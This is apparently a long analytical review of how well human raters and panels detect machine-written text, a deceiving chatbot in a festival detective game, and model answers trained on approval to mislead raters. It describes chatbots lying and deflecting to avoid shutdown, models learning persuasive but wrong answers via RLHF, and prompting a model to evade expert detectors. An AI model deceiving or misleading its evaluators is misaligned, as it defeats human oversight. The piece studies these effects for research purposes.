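| Expert 3 | grammar, lists of three | 0 | 1 | 64 |
| Expert 4 | flow and specific detail | 30 | 0 | 13 |
| Expert 5 | whether quotations sound natural | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| Majority | | 30 | 0 | 1 |

The experts made 140 errors in total, and the most accurate expert made 12. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, which was written by o1-pro but labeled as human writing.

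### Working out a majority from unequal raters

In the humanized round, the panel succeeded even though Expert 3 marked almost every article as human and caught none of the machine-written ones. Condorcet's formula doesn't fit raters this unequal, but the probability is easy to work out by hand.

A majority needs three votes out of five. Expert 4 always voted correctly and Expert 3 never did, so at least two of the other three had to be right. Their hit rates were 0.900, 0.867 and 0.933. If their errors were independent, the probabilities are:

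- all three right: 0.900 × 0.867 × 0.933 = 0.728
- only Expert 5 wrong: 0.900 × 0.867 × 0.067 = 0.052
- only Expert 2 wrong: 0.900 × 0.133 × 0.933 = 0.112
- only Expert 1 wrong: 0.100 × 0.867 × 0.933 = 0.081

The sum is 0.973, so an independent panel would catch about 29 of the 30 articles on average. The real panel caught all 30, which an independent panel with these hit rates would do 44% of the time.

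The five raters have an average hit rate of 74%. If five independent raters each had that hit rate, their majority would be right only 89% of the time. The real panel did better because most of its errors came from one person, who has only one vote. The average hit rate therefore isn't enough to predict a panel's accuracy, even when errors are independent.

Catching all 30 articles is only weak evidence that the experts' errors were independent. Experts 1, 2 and 5 had nine misses between them, and the majority would fail only on an article that two of them missed. That could have happened on at most four articles, so the panel was bound to catch at least 26. The full set of 300 articles is a slightly better test. The same calculation across every round, counting false alarms as well as misses, gives about 1.3 expected majority errors if errors were independent. The panel made one, which is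 consistent with independence but can't rule out a modest correlation.

The experts' explanations suggest that their errors may have overlapped so little because they looked for different clues. Only Expert 1 noticed that machines reuse the same names for invented people. Russell and colleagues found an Emily or a Sarah in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Expert 5 looked for quotations that no one would say aloud. Expert 2 had never used Claude and depended heavily on known machine vocabulary. When Claude replaced GPT-4o, Expert 2 caught only 80% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. The other experts were relying on other clues, and the majority vote was still correct on every article.

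Expert 3 had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Ordinary readers made the same kind of error about dating profiles, but it did no harm here because nobody else on the panel made it. If Expert 2 had shared the habit, the other three experts would all have had to be right, and the expected hit rate would have fallen to 84%, while if a third expert had also shared it, the panel would have caught nothing.

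Russell and colleagues suggest training every expert to recognize the features that the others noticed. This would probably make each expert more accurate, but it could also make them more alike, so that a model that avoids all of those features could fool all five of them.

In the humanized round, the researchers tried something close to that attack. They paid each expert for a list of clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would evade a reader who was using it. The experts' average hit rate fell only from 79% to 74%, and their majority vote was no less accurate. The researchers report that the articles still had recognizable patterns, such as using titles like "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than human journalists do. The attack was mild, however, because o1-pro had only a page of advice and no feedback on which articles escaped detection, whereas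 Jakesch and colleagues could learn what readers believe from thousands of human judgements.

### How the experts were chosen

The study's title describes its experts as people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing, but the researchers also selected them for accuracy. In a pilot, five people with varied backgrounds judged the first 60 articles, and only one, who edited machine-written text every day, did well. The researchers then recruited ten more people who edited or wrote professionally and often used language models. They first judged five articles that most of the pilot group had got wrong. The five who got at least four right went on to judge the rest of the 60 articles, and four of them reached the required 90%. These four and the top performer from the pilot made up the panel.

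So six of the ten recruits with the right background didn't qualify. Some of them may have been quite good, since a five-article test is crude, and someone who is right 80% of the time would fail it about one time in four. But the study doesn't show that frequent users in general are accurate. One of the four unsuccessful readers in the first experiment also used language models daily, though not for writing. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a researcher who tests professional editors and writers can find some who are very good at spotting machine-written text. Four passes out of ten is compatible with a true pass rate between about 12% and 74%.

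Luck doesn't explain the panel's skill, because a person who guesses has practically no chance of getting 54 of 60 articles right. But the researchers chose the experts for their performance on the first 60 articles, so the perfect majority in that round was close to guaranteed. The other 240 articles are the fair test, and the majority made one error on them. Passing a test on one model's text didn't guarantee the same ability on another's. Expert 3 qualified with exactly 54 correct answers and made only two errors in the next two rounds, but then missed 55 of the 60 articles that o1-pro wrote.

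Choosing raters by a test improves accuracy far more here than recruiting more of them. If the unsuccessful readers' rates of 56.7% and 52% were exact, it would take more than 1,000 independent readers like them to classify both kinds of article correctly 95% of the time. Such a panel probably can't exist, because with the level of agreement Jakesch and colleagues measured, no number of readers would give more information than about 15 independent ones.

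Questionnaires are a weaker substitute for a test. In the profile experiments, people with more technical knowledge did no better than others, and those with a university degree did about one percentage point worse. A test needs an answer key, and one for machine authorship is cheap to make. The GPT-4o articles cost less than two dollars to generate.

### Other readers in 2026

Most ordinary readers in newer studies fall between these two extremes. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts, half of them machine-written, from ten genres. Participants were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly toward answering "human". Their accuracy barely changed with practice, but it varied with the genre and the model that wrote the text. Factual or highly structured texts were easier to identify.

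After the researchers discarded low-quality answers, 7,943 judgements remained, or about 16 for each text. If 15 readers had judged each text independently with 59% accuracy, their majority would have been right 76% of the time. This figure is optimistic because it ignores shared errors and treats all genres as equally hard, yet it is still well below the 88% that two automatic detectors reached on the same texts.

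Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude that people can't tell machine-written news from human-written news. They collected 2,318 judgements of news items from 1,054 participants, who moved a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". Average scores for machine-written and human-written items didn't differ significantly, and text from each of the six models tested, the newest of which was GPT-4o, scored near the middle of the scale.

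The data don't support so firm a no. About 98% of the items were machine-written, which leaves about 46 judgements of human writing for the comparison. Even if readers had been as good at this as people are at detecting lies (a d′ of 0.24), a sample this unbalanced would have produced a null result more often than not. The published counts are also inconsistent. According to the paper, every participant judged at least five items, which would come to more than 5,000 judgements.

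Differences between models also vary across datasets. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which used a smaller dataset from the same platform, found that readers mistook GPT-4's text for human writing far more often than any other model's. The larger study did not find this gap.

Readers did best in *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which collected short justifications for answers to 60 moral scenarios, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Half came from people and half from an earlier or a later version of GPT-3.5, both already old when the raters saw the text in 2024. Raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the machine-written half came from the earlier version and 71% when it came from the later one. The researchers then had a model shorten the earlier version's answers, add typing errors and imitate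 human examples, which made the answers harder to recognize. For dilemmas like the bridge one, accuracy fell below 60%.

The raters used some of the same cues as the people who read dating profiles. They were right to treat first-person language as a sign of a human author, because people justifying a moral choice wrote "I" more often than GPT-3.5 did. That cue had been useless for the dating profiles because nearly everyone writes them in the first person.

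At first, typing errors were a good cue that a person had written the text. After humanization, machine-written and human texts contained the same number of errors, but raters still treated errors as a sign of human writing.

The study can't show how well a panel would have done, because each justification went to a single rater. If raters were independent and right 71% of the time on every item, a majority of five would be right 85% of the time. Readers also agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to a bias against AI, but readers may also have assumed that views they liked came from a person. In either case, raters who judge some other property of a text may also be reacting to who they think wrote it.

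Readers with very little information can do worse than chance. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 people saw pairs of decisions from simple economic games and tried to pick the one a language model had made. They mostly performed at chance, but they reached 56% in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model always cooperated and people sometimes didn't. In a coordination game they fell significantly below 50%, so a larger crowd voting on those decisions would probably have done worse than a single reader. When the raters could also read a written justification for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game.

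### Newer models and what is unknown about expert panels

The newest model whose text an expert panel has judged in these studies is o1-pro, from December 2024. More recent work has mostly measured how well language models judge who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested 72 models on documents from 24 public collections, asking each model who wrote the text and who had the ideas. Their co-authors include Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, as well as an employee of Pangram, which sells a detector of machine-written text.

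In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified all the fully human texts and 96.5% of the fully machine-written ones. Some of the documents were probably in the models' training data, but accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so recent models still have recognizable habits of style. A human panel that failed on such text would be missing a signal that exists. It is unclear whether people can learn to see it. The experts of 2025 relied on words and names that particular models overused, and developers can remove those.

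The human experts are also hard to compare with machines on false accusations, which matter most when a teacher or an editor has to act on the verdict. The expert majority wrongly flagged none of 150 human articles, but a panel with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would do the same about one time in twenty, so the true rate could be that high. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 human documents, of which Pangram flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. A panel would have to judge about 3,000 human articles without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.1%. Five experts cost about $14 per article in the 2025 study, so that test would cost more than $40,000. By comparison, having OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read 1,000 documents costs $27.

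None of these studies tested a second expert panel, so the near-perfect record is known to hold only for five people reading American journalism in English. Each article they read was also either entirely human or entirely machine-written. Much real text is a mixture, which Desai and colleagues found is also harder for models to classify. Fable 5.2 recognized machine prose only 81% of the time when the ideas came from a person. Part of the difficulty comes from how the texts are labeled. Some collections count a human text as machine-written after a model has changed about 2% of its words, and a panel that calls such a text human may be using a different definition of "human".

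## Finding the chatbot that lies

A model's habits of style run through everything it writes, but a lie may take up only one sentence of an otherwise honest conversation. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) turned the search for such lies into a detective game for visitors to an Italian science festival. The visitors found the lying chatbot slightly more often than chance. Only one person judged each conversation, so we can't tell from this game how well a panel would do. In one set of psychology experiments comparing groups with individuals at catching human liars, small groups benefited from discussion, but combining their separate judgements helped almost not at all.

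### The game and its results

The player is a detective who questions two chatbots about a crime. Both chatbots have the basic facts of the case and instructions to persuade the detective not to shut them off. One must always tell the truth. The other committed the crime and is allowed to lie. The player can ask each of them up to four questions, and neither chatbot sees the other's conversation. The player then chooses one to shut off. The game assigns the two roles at random in every session, so the researchers know the correct answer.

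In the first of three cases, somebody has sent an insulting email from a festival's official account. In the second, somebody has stolen a university's bank passwords to buy parts for a small supercomputer. In the third, a villain disguised as a superhero has robbed a laboratory and keeps up the disguise during questioning. The honest chatbot sometimes withholds information. In the password case, it was out of action for an hour on the evening of the theft, is embarrassed about this, and is instructed to mention it only if the detective asks about that time. A player who correctly senses that a chatbot is hiding something could therefore shut off the wrong one.

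Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Over three days, players completed 415 sessions and found the deceiver in 235 of them, or 56.6%. If they had all been guessing, they would have found 207.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(415 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10.2. The actual total is 27.5 higher, so

z = 27.5 / 10.2 = 2.7.

Random guessing would produce a total at least that far from half, in either direction, about 7 times in 1,000. This holds even if some visitors played several times, because the game draws new roles for each session. So the players had some information about which chatbot was lying, though not much. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 52% to 61%.

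Accuracy varied by case. Candussio and colleagues identified the case in 322 sessions, and the last row of the table was calculated by subtraction.

| Case | Sessions | Deceiver found |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting email | 147 | 59.9% |
| Stolen passwords | 83 | 55.4% |
| Disguised villain | 92 | 46.7% |
| Not identified | 93 | 62.4% |

The researchers suggest that the villain was harder to catch because it was faking an identity as well as lying about facts. That may be right, but if the three cases were equally hard, differences this large would still turn up about one time in seven (p = 0.14). If people are right less than half the time about the villain, a bigger panel would tend to do worse than a smaller one. The 92 sessions can't show whether they are, because the results are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 37% and 57%.

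The 322 identified sessions also make the overall result look less secure. Players were right in 55% of them, which by itself is not significantly better than guessing (z = 1.8).

### What the players tried

In 37% of sessions, the player directly accused a chatbot, for example by saying it was lying. These players found the deceiver 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for players who made no accusation. Candussio and colleagues suspect that accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation lets the deceiver give a convincing denial. Alternatively, players may have resorted to accusations when the conversation had given them no useful clues, in which case the accusation did no harm. The gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (z = 1.9).

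No other strategy clearly helped. Players who asked about particular facts of the case, such as timestamps or access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. In about two-thirds of sessions, players asked both chatbots nearly the same questions, but players who found the deceiver had done this only slightly more often than those who didn't. A few asked one chatbot what the other would say, as in the riddle of the two guards, one of whom always lies. That trick depends on a liar who lies every time, and the deceiving chatbot could tell the truth whenever that was more convincing.

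Asking more questions didn't help either. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the overall average.

### The signal in the answers

The two chatbots talked differently. Candussio and colleagues labeled every answer with the role of the chatbot that gave it and counted a few surface features.

| Average per answer | Honest chatbot | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
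| Questions asked back | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Hedging expressions ("perhaps", "I don't remember") | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The clearest difference is that the deceiver asked the detective a question three times as often. If the chatbots' questions fall at random among their answers, a player who asked all eight questions, ignored what the chatbots claimed, and shut off whichever one asked more questions back, tossing a coin to settle ties, would be right about 74% of the time.

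The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on these four features and tested it on sessions not used in training. It picked the deceiver 75.6% of the time, 19 points better than the players. Its most useful feature was the difference in questions asked back, and its least useful was length. Choosing the chatbot that used fewer words worked 60.8% of the time, which is too close to the players' 56.6% to count as a clear improvement.

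The comparison favors the classifier in one respect, because it learned from hundreds of solved cases and most of the players probably had none to learn from. The researchers also tested it on the same three cases it had learned from, with the same instructions to the chatbots. Those instructions may have created the signal. In the email case, they tell the deceiver to "divert without giving a direct answer" if the detective asks how it sent the message, and the other two cases contain similar wording. Answering a question with a question is an obvious way to obey, so the classifier may have detected chatbots instructed to change the subject. A chatbot that lies for some other reason, or one told to lie in plain and confident sentences, might not ask any more questions than an honest one.

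Candussio and colleagues conclude that players didn't use the best clue, and describe their accuracy as consistent with ignoring it entirely. That accuracy is also consistent with using the clue some of the time. Players who agreed with the classifier's choice in a quarter of sessions and guessed in the rest would be right about 56% of the time. Some players may also have noticed the questions and taken them as a sign of openness. The researchers could find out how players used the clue by checking which features predict their verdicts, as Jakesch and colleagues did for dating profiles.

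### What one judge per conversation can establish

A single player's verdict is very weak evidence. Before anyone plays, each chatbot has a 50% chance of being the deceiver, and a player's decision to shut one off raises that chance to 56.6%. In a two-way choice, 56.6% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.566), or about 0.24, which is also the average Bond and DePaulo found for people judging human liars.

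We might expect the players to have done better than that, because this game always has exactly one deceiver and the player has to name it, so a reluctance to call anyone a liar does no harm. One condition that helps people detect lies, according to ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), is having less to fear for their relationships or reputation when they accuse someone of lying. Shutting off a chatbot in a game carries no such risk.

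Combining many weak verdicts like these can still reveal which chatbot lies. If the same chatbot were the deceiver in every session and the other were always honest, each session would add an independent vote on which one was the deceiver. With players of this accuracy, the majority vote across about 150 sessions would be right 95% of the time.

The 415 sessions provide no guidance on how well a panel would judge a single conversation. The table shows three ways the conversations could differ, each of which would produce the same 56.6% among single judges.

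| How readers would react to the conversations | Accuracy of a very large panel |
|---|---|
| 56.6% of readers are right about every conversation | nearly 100% |
| Everyone is right about 56.6% of conversations and wrong about the others | 56.6% |
| 90% of readers are right about 30% of conversations, and about 42% are right about the others | 30% |

With one verdict per conversation, a researcher can't tell a misleading conversation from an unlucky player.

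### An experiment with stored conversations

A researcher can find out by having many people read the same conversations. Candussio and colleagues have already saved all 415. Each could go to 25 readers who work alone, don't know how the original player voted, and choose which of the two chatbots was the deceiver. If every reader took 25 conversations, this would need 415 readers and produce 10,375 verdicts. The researcher should swap the positions of the two chatbots for half of the readers, and shouldn't reveal any answers until the end, since readers who see them could learn to recognize the deceiver's habits.

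If readers are as accurate as the players were, their errors are independent, and all conversations are equally hard, the majority of 25 readers will be right about 75% of the time. If readers all make the same errors, the majority will be right 57% of the time. The uncertainty on the panel's accuracy would be about two percentage points, so the experiment could easily distinguish these outcomes.

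It would also show how much the conversations differ. Random variation alone would give the share of correct readers a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across conversations. An error correlation of 0.1 would raise this to about 18 points and lower the panel's accuracy to roughly 64%. The conversations that most readers got wrong would be worth reading closely, because adding more votes would not correct those errors.

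Unlike players, readers of a stored conversation can't ask follow-up questions about a weak answer. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports an argument by the psychologist Tim Levine and his team that most experiments wrongly make the judge a passive observer who looks for telltale signs, when real interrogators catch liars by asking strategic questions. But readers can compare both sets of answers side by side and have no theory of their own to defend, and the players' questions don't seem to have helped them much. Readers could be more or less accurate than players, so the researcher would have to measure individual accuracy again with readers before drawing any conclusion about panels.

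### Human liars: pooling against discussion

For human liars, Klein and Epley compared individuals, individuals whose judgements they combined afterwards, and groups who talked. In their first experiment, people watched ten short videos of speakers who were either telling the truth or telling small "white" lies. Some watched alone. Others watched in groups of three, discussed each video, and gave a joint verdict. The researchers also put together groups on paper, called nominal groups, by averaging the judgements of three people who had never spoken to each other. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* gives the results:

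| Judges | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 53.6% |
| Nominal groups of three | 54% |
| Groups of three who talked | 61.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from detecting lies. Groups caught 63.9% of them, while individuals caught 51.2%. Greater suspicion alone can't explain this, because the groups also judged truths slightly better than individuals did. Klein and Epley conclude that groups did better because discussion brought out information that individuals had missed, not because of statistical pooling or a loss of trust.

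Three people are too few for pooling to achieve much. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of three independent judges with 53.6% accuracy is right 55.4% of the time. The nominal groups did slightly worse than that, but even perfect independence would have gained them less than two percentage points over a single judge. An independent panel would need about 17 such people to match three who talked. So the experiment doesn't rule out that a large silent panel would beat a small talking one.

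In practice, talking may still be the only one of the two methods that reaches 61.7%. A panel cannot reach an effective size of 17 if its members' errors have a correlation of about 0.06 or more, and the correlation among people who judged dating profiles was slightly higher than that.

Klein and Epley also tested other kinds of lies and other group sizes. According to Scientific American, groups of six were no better than groups of three at spotting falsehoods. The group advantage also appeared when lies had consequences, in an experiment using clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which contestants can lie to each other for prizes of up to £100,000. In the last experiment, some participants discussed each video before judging it alone, and others judged it alone first. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* reports that the first judgement influenced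 the second, and that people seemed to do better individually when the discussion came first.

### Groups that exchange written reasons

Live discussion is expensive to arrange and hard to combine with a large panel. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* (Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, 2021) tested a cheaper substitute in which people read one another's reasons without meeting. The material was also closer to chatbot text, consisting of 16 written descriptions of a holiday, half of them invented.

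Fifty people first judged every story and wrote their reasons. Then 200 new participants judged the same stories, read the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 people drawn at random from the original fifty, and judged again. A control group of 50 read a short summary of the story instead of other people's views. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after this reading.

| Views shown | Lies, before | Lies, after | Truths, before | Truths, after |
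|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (summary only) | 52.5% | 45.5% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| 1 | 60.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 61.0% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 66.5% | 74.3% | 75.3% |
| 13 | 57.8% | 64.3% | 69.5% | 71.5% |

Reading other people's views helped, again mostly with lies. The overall gain was 1 point with one view and 4.3 points with thirteen, but the differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. Reconsidering alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since the control group got worse on its second attempt. However, the difference between the control group and the people who saw one view was not quite significant (p = 0.051), and the larger groups had no control of their own.

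The gains look small given the information participants had. The views they read were right 69.7% of the time on average. If that share had been the same for every story, a participant who adopted the majority verdict of thirteen people would have been right about 93% of the time. The participants who saw thirteen views ended up right 67.9% of the time. They don't seem to have counted votes, because the share of views that contradicted their own verdict didn't predict whether they changed it.

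A researcher with the same thirteen verdicts would probably have done better by counting them. But Hamlin and colleagues deliberately chose stories that about 60% of earlier judges got right, and counting works when most judges are right.

Other studies of groups and lies disagree. Hamlin and colleagues cite two in which groups did better and two in which they didn't. In one of the first two, groups did better only when the members already knew each other as a group. Of the two that found no improvement, one used pairs. The other used groups of three to six but only two speakers, so its result may reflect something peculiar to those speakers.

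### What discussion adds and what it costs

A vote records a person's conclusion but not the reason for it. If one of 25 readers notices that a chatbot keeps answering questions with questions, her observation affects only her own vote. In a discussion, she can point it out and the others can check. Discussion helps most when people have noticed different things, or when the majority has accepted an explanation that one good objection would refute.

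In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) tested this with statements about politics and general knowledge, including claims by real politicians. Small groups voted on whether each statement was true, some after a free-form online chat and some without. Chatting made the groups more accurate on statements that individuals tended to get wrong, but less accurate on those they tended to get right. People used the chat to share facts and reason together about the difficult statements. There was less to gain on the easy ones, and chatting could sway a majority that had been correct.

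That pattern fits the experiments on lies reasonably well. Individuals in Klein and Epley's first experiment caught barely half of the lies, so discussion could help a lot. People judge true and false social media posts correctly about three times in four, and on that task groups of three who talk do about as well as a majority vote among three who don't. The pattern also means that a researcher can't know in advance whether discussion will help with a given chatbot conversation, since that depends on whether most readers would have judged it correctly.

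Talking also lets someone who is wrong persuade the others. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) reports experiments on pairs, which found that people's confidence depends on how widely others share their answer rather than on whether it is correct. Going with the more confident member of a pair worked well when most people were right, but when most were wrong, it produced worse decisions than the better member would have made alone. In the password case, a confident reader who had noticed the honest chatbot's embarrassment could lead a group to the wrong verdict.

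The statistical cost is easy to calculate. Three people who have talked until they agree supply one verdict, not three, and a hundred people in one long discussion also supply one. A researcher can limit this cost by dividing the panel into many small groups that never meet. Take 99 people with the accuracies from Klein and Epley's first experiment, and assume that all the videos are equally hard:

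| Arrangement | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, error correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 people judging alone | 76% | 59% |
| 33 groups of three, one verdict each | 92% | 75% |

Dividing the panel into groups leaves only a third as many votes, but each vote is so much better that the groups still do better overall. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a similar result from an experiment with a live audience of more than 5,000. People estimated quantities alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. In the 280 groups with complete data, the average of the group answers was better than the average of the individual ones. But small groups don't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. The audience's individual guesses at the number of Roman emperors averaged 19.5, while the correct number was 134.

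Researchers can also collect private verdicts before and after a discussion. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, did this with numerical questions, such as the height of the tallest building, and found that people's second estimates were more accurate. The first round provides independent verdicts that a researcher can use to measure how far errors overlap. But answering first may also make people benefit less from the discussion. Klein and Epley's participants were influenced by their first answers, and Hamlin's were slow to change theirs even when thirteen other people had explained their reasons. To get the full benefit of both independent verdicts and discussion, a researcher would need two separate panels for the same chatbot conversations, one that votes without talking and one that talks before anybody commits to an answer.

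## When answers are persuasive but wrong

Developers train chatbots on which replies people approve of, and that training can make wrong answers harder for a panel to catch. The deceiver in the detective game was told to lie but was not trained on which lies the visitors believed. In a 2024 experiment, raters misjudged 42.9% of a model's answers to reading questions before the model was trained on human approval and 58.5% afterward.

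### How training on approval lines up raters' mistakes

Suppose the airline's chatbot gives two kinds of wrong answer about refunds. Some contradict themselves, and 20% of raters approve of them. Others cite a rule that sounds real but doesn't exist, and 70% approve of those. Training on approval makes answers that more raters approve of more common. The table shows what happens if the convincing kind grows from half of all wrong answers to 90%, assuming raters judge independently.

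| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one rater accepts a wrong answer | 45% | 65% |
| Wrong answers that a very large panel accepts | 50% | 90% |

One rater's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises by 20 percentage points, but the panel's rises by 40. Training has removed most of the wrong answers that a majority would have caught, so most raters accept the ones that remain. The correlation between raters' errors hardly changes, rising from 0.21 to 0.25 if half of the chatbot's answers are right and 20% of raters wrongly reject each of those.

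The reward model adds to the problem because it learns from many people's choices. One rater's dislike of bullet points has little effect on the scores if the others don't care, but a weakness that most raters share, such as trusting any rule that includes a number or liking a chatbot that agrees with them, has a large effect. Training therefore exploits shared errors the most, and pooling ratings can't cancel these.

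The same process makes a model more accurate if raters can usually tell right answers from wrong ones. The danger is greatest on questions where it is easier for a model to become convincing than correct.

### An experiment with readers and programmers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks, using small models that are long out of date. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students.

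In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a given problem. Ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. In both tasks, the researchers had dropped people who performed badly or carelessly in a practice round, and they paid raters more for correct judgements. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

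The researchers trained the reading model twice, with a different reward model each time. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose the better of two replies. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for a quick human check.

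| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

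Error rates rose for 71% of readers when the model was trained with the task-specific reward, 76% of readers when it was trained with the general one, and 90% of programmers, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. It wasn't due to less effort either, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

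The programming task suggests how raters could make the same mistakes. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the trained model passed all three to five tests. If a program fails only on very large numbers, everyone who tests it only with small ones will miss the fault.

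### What an error rate above 50% means for a majority

After task-specific training, readers were right 41.5% of the time. If each reader had that chance of being right on every question and judged independently, a majority vote of 35 readers would be right only 15% of the time, compared with 80% before training. A larger panel would be right even less often.

But a panel can do much better with the same average individual accuracy. Suppose a bare majority of readers is right on 83% of the questions and nobody is right on the rest. Average individual accuracy is still about 41.5%, yet a very large panel is right 83% of the time. In general, if average accuracy a is below 50%, the panel's accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 2a. If a is above 50%, it can be anywhere from 2a − 1 to 100%.

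| Task and reward | Possible accuracy of a very large panel, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 14% to 100% | 0% to 83% |
| Reading, general | 18% to 100% | 4% to 100% |
| Programming | 37% to 100% | 9% to 100% |

These ranges overlap so much that the averages alone don't prove training made a panel worse. Settling that would take many verdicts on each question, but Wen and colleagues report the accuracy of individual judgements.

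An error rate above 50% also means that, if half of the answers are right, raters approve of wrong answers more often than right ones. With 65.1% approval for wrong answers and an overall error rate of 58.5%, right answers would get about 48% approval. Moving the cut-off helped panels of reluctant lie detectors, but it wouldn't help here, because higher approval would be a sign of a wrong answer.

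For programming, the paper does contain a clue about shared errors. Raters' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct, and 0.63 with one another's scores. If the raters had nothing in common except their response to the truth, the second figure would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Removing the part that the truth explains leaves a correlation of

(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.51.

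However large, a panel with that much shared error is no more informative than about two independent raters. The estimate comes from only ten programmers. They had relevant experience and could run the code, so less able raters might share even more of their errors.

### Doubts about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They call their evidence "not comprehensive" in a forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, and they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

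In the original paper, the reading model received the question and the two answers during training, but not the passage, so it had little to judge by except how plausible each answer sounded. This made arguing well much easier to learn than being right. The programming reward had a similar weakness, because a program that passed two easy tests lost no reward for failing the harder ones.

The raters still made real errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the choice of reward mattered, not just the extra training. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a badly chosen reward can produce answers that mislead capable raters, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported a similar pattern, in which evaluators' satisfaction and four kinds of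 misleading language both rose after approval training.

### Whether judges notice a biased argument

A rater might accept an argument and still notice something unfair about it. If enough raters did, a researcher could pool their suspicions even when their verdicts were wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) collected reports of such suspicions from 369 people. Each person read one debate in which two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story. For 297 of them, the researchers had planted one of four kinds of bias on one side of the debate, and the other 72 read debates without any.

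After giving a verdict, the judges rated how noticeable any biased debating was on a seven-point scale, and any rating above the lowest, "Not at all", counted as a report of bias. Among judges whose debates had planted bias, 49.3% to 61.1% reported bias, depending on the kind, compared with 48.6% of judges whose debates had none planted.

The lowest and highest rates are 0.7 and 12.5 points above the false-alarm rate of 48.6%. This is a better baseline than 50% because an uninformed judge need not say yes half the time, and a stricter question would probably have produced fewer reports for both kinds of debate. Compared with 50%, the lowest rate looks slightly worse than guessing and the highest looks 11 points better.

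The next table shows how well a panel could use these gaps to tell biased debates from unbiased ones. It assumes that judges are independent, half the debates are biased, the report rate is the same for all debates within each group, and the cut-off is halfway between the two groups' rates.

| Judges reporting the planted bias | Gap from 48.6% | Accuracy of 100 judges | Judges needed for 90% accuracy |
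|---|---|---|---|
| 49.3% (lowest of the four kinds) | 0.7 points | 53% | about 31,000 |
| 55.2% (all four combined) | 6.6 points | 75% | about 370 |
| 61.1% (highest of the four kinds) | 12.5 points | 90% | about 100 |

At the low end, a hundred judges together are barely better than a coin toss at telling a biased debate from an unbiased one. The expected totals are 49.3 reports for a biased debate and 48.6 for an unbiased one, but each total typically varies by about five by chance.

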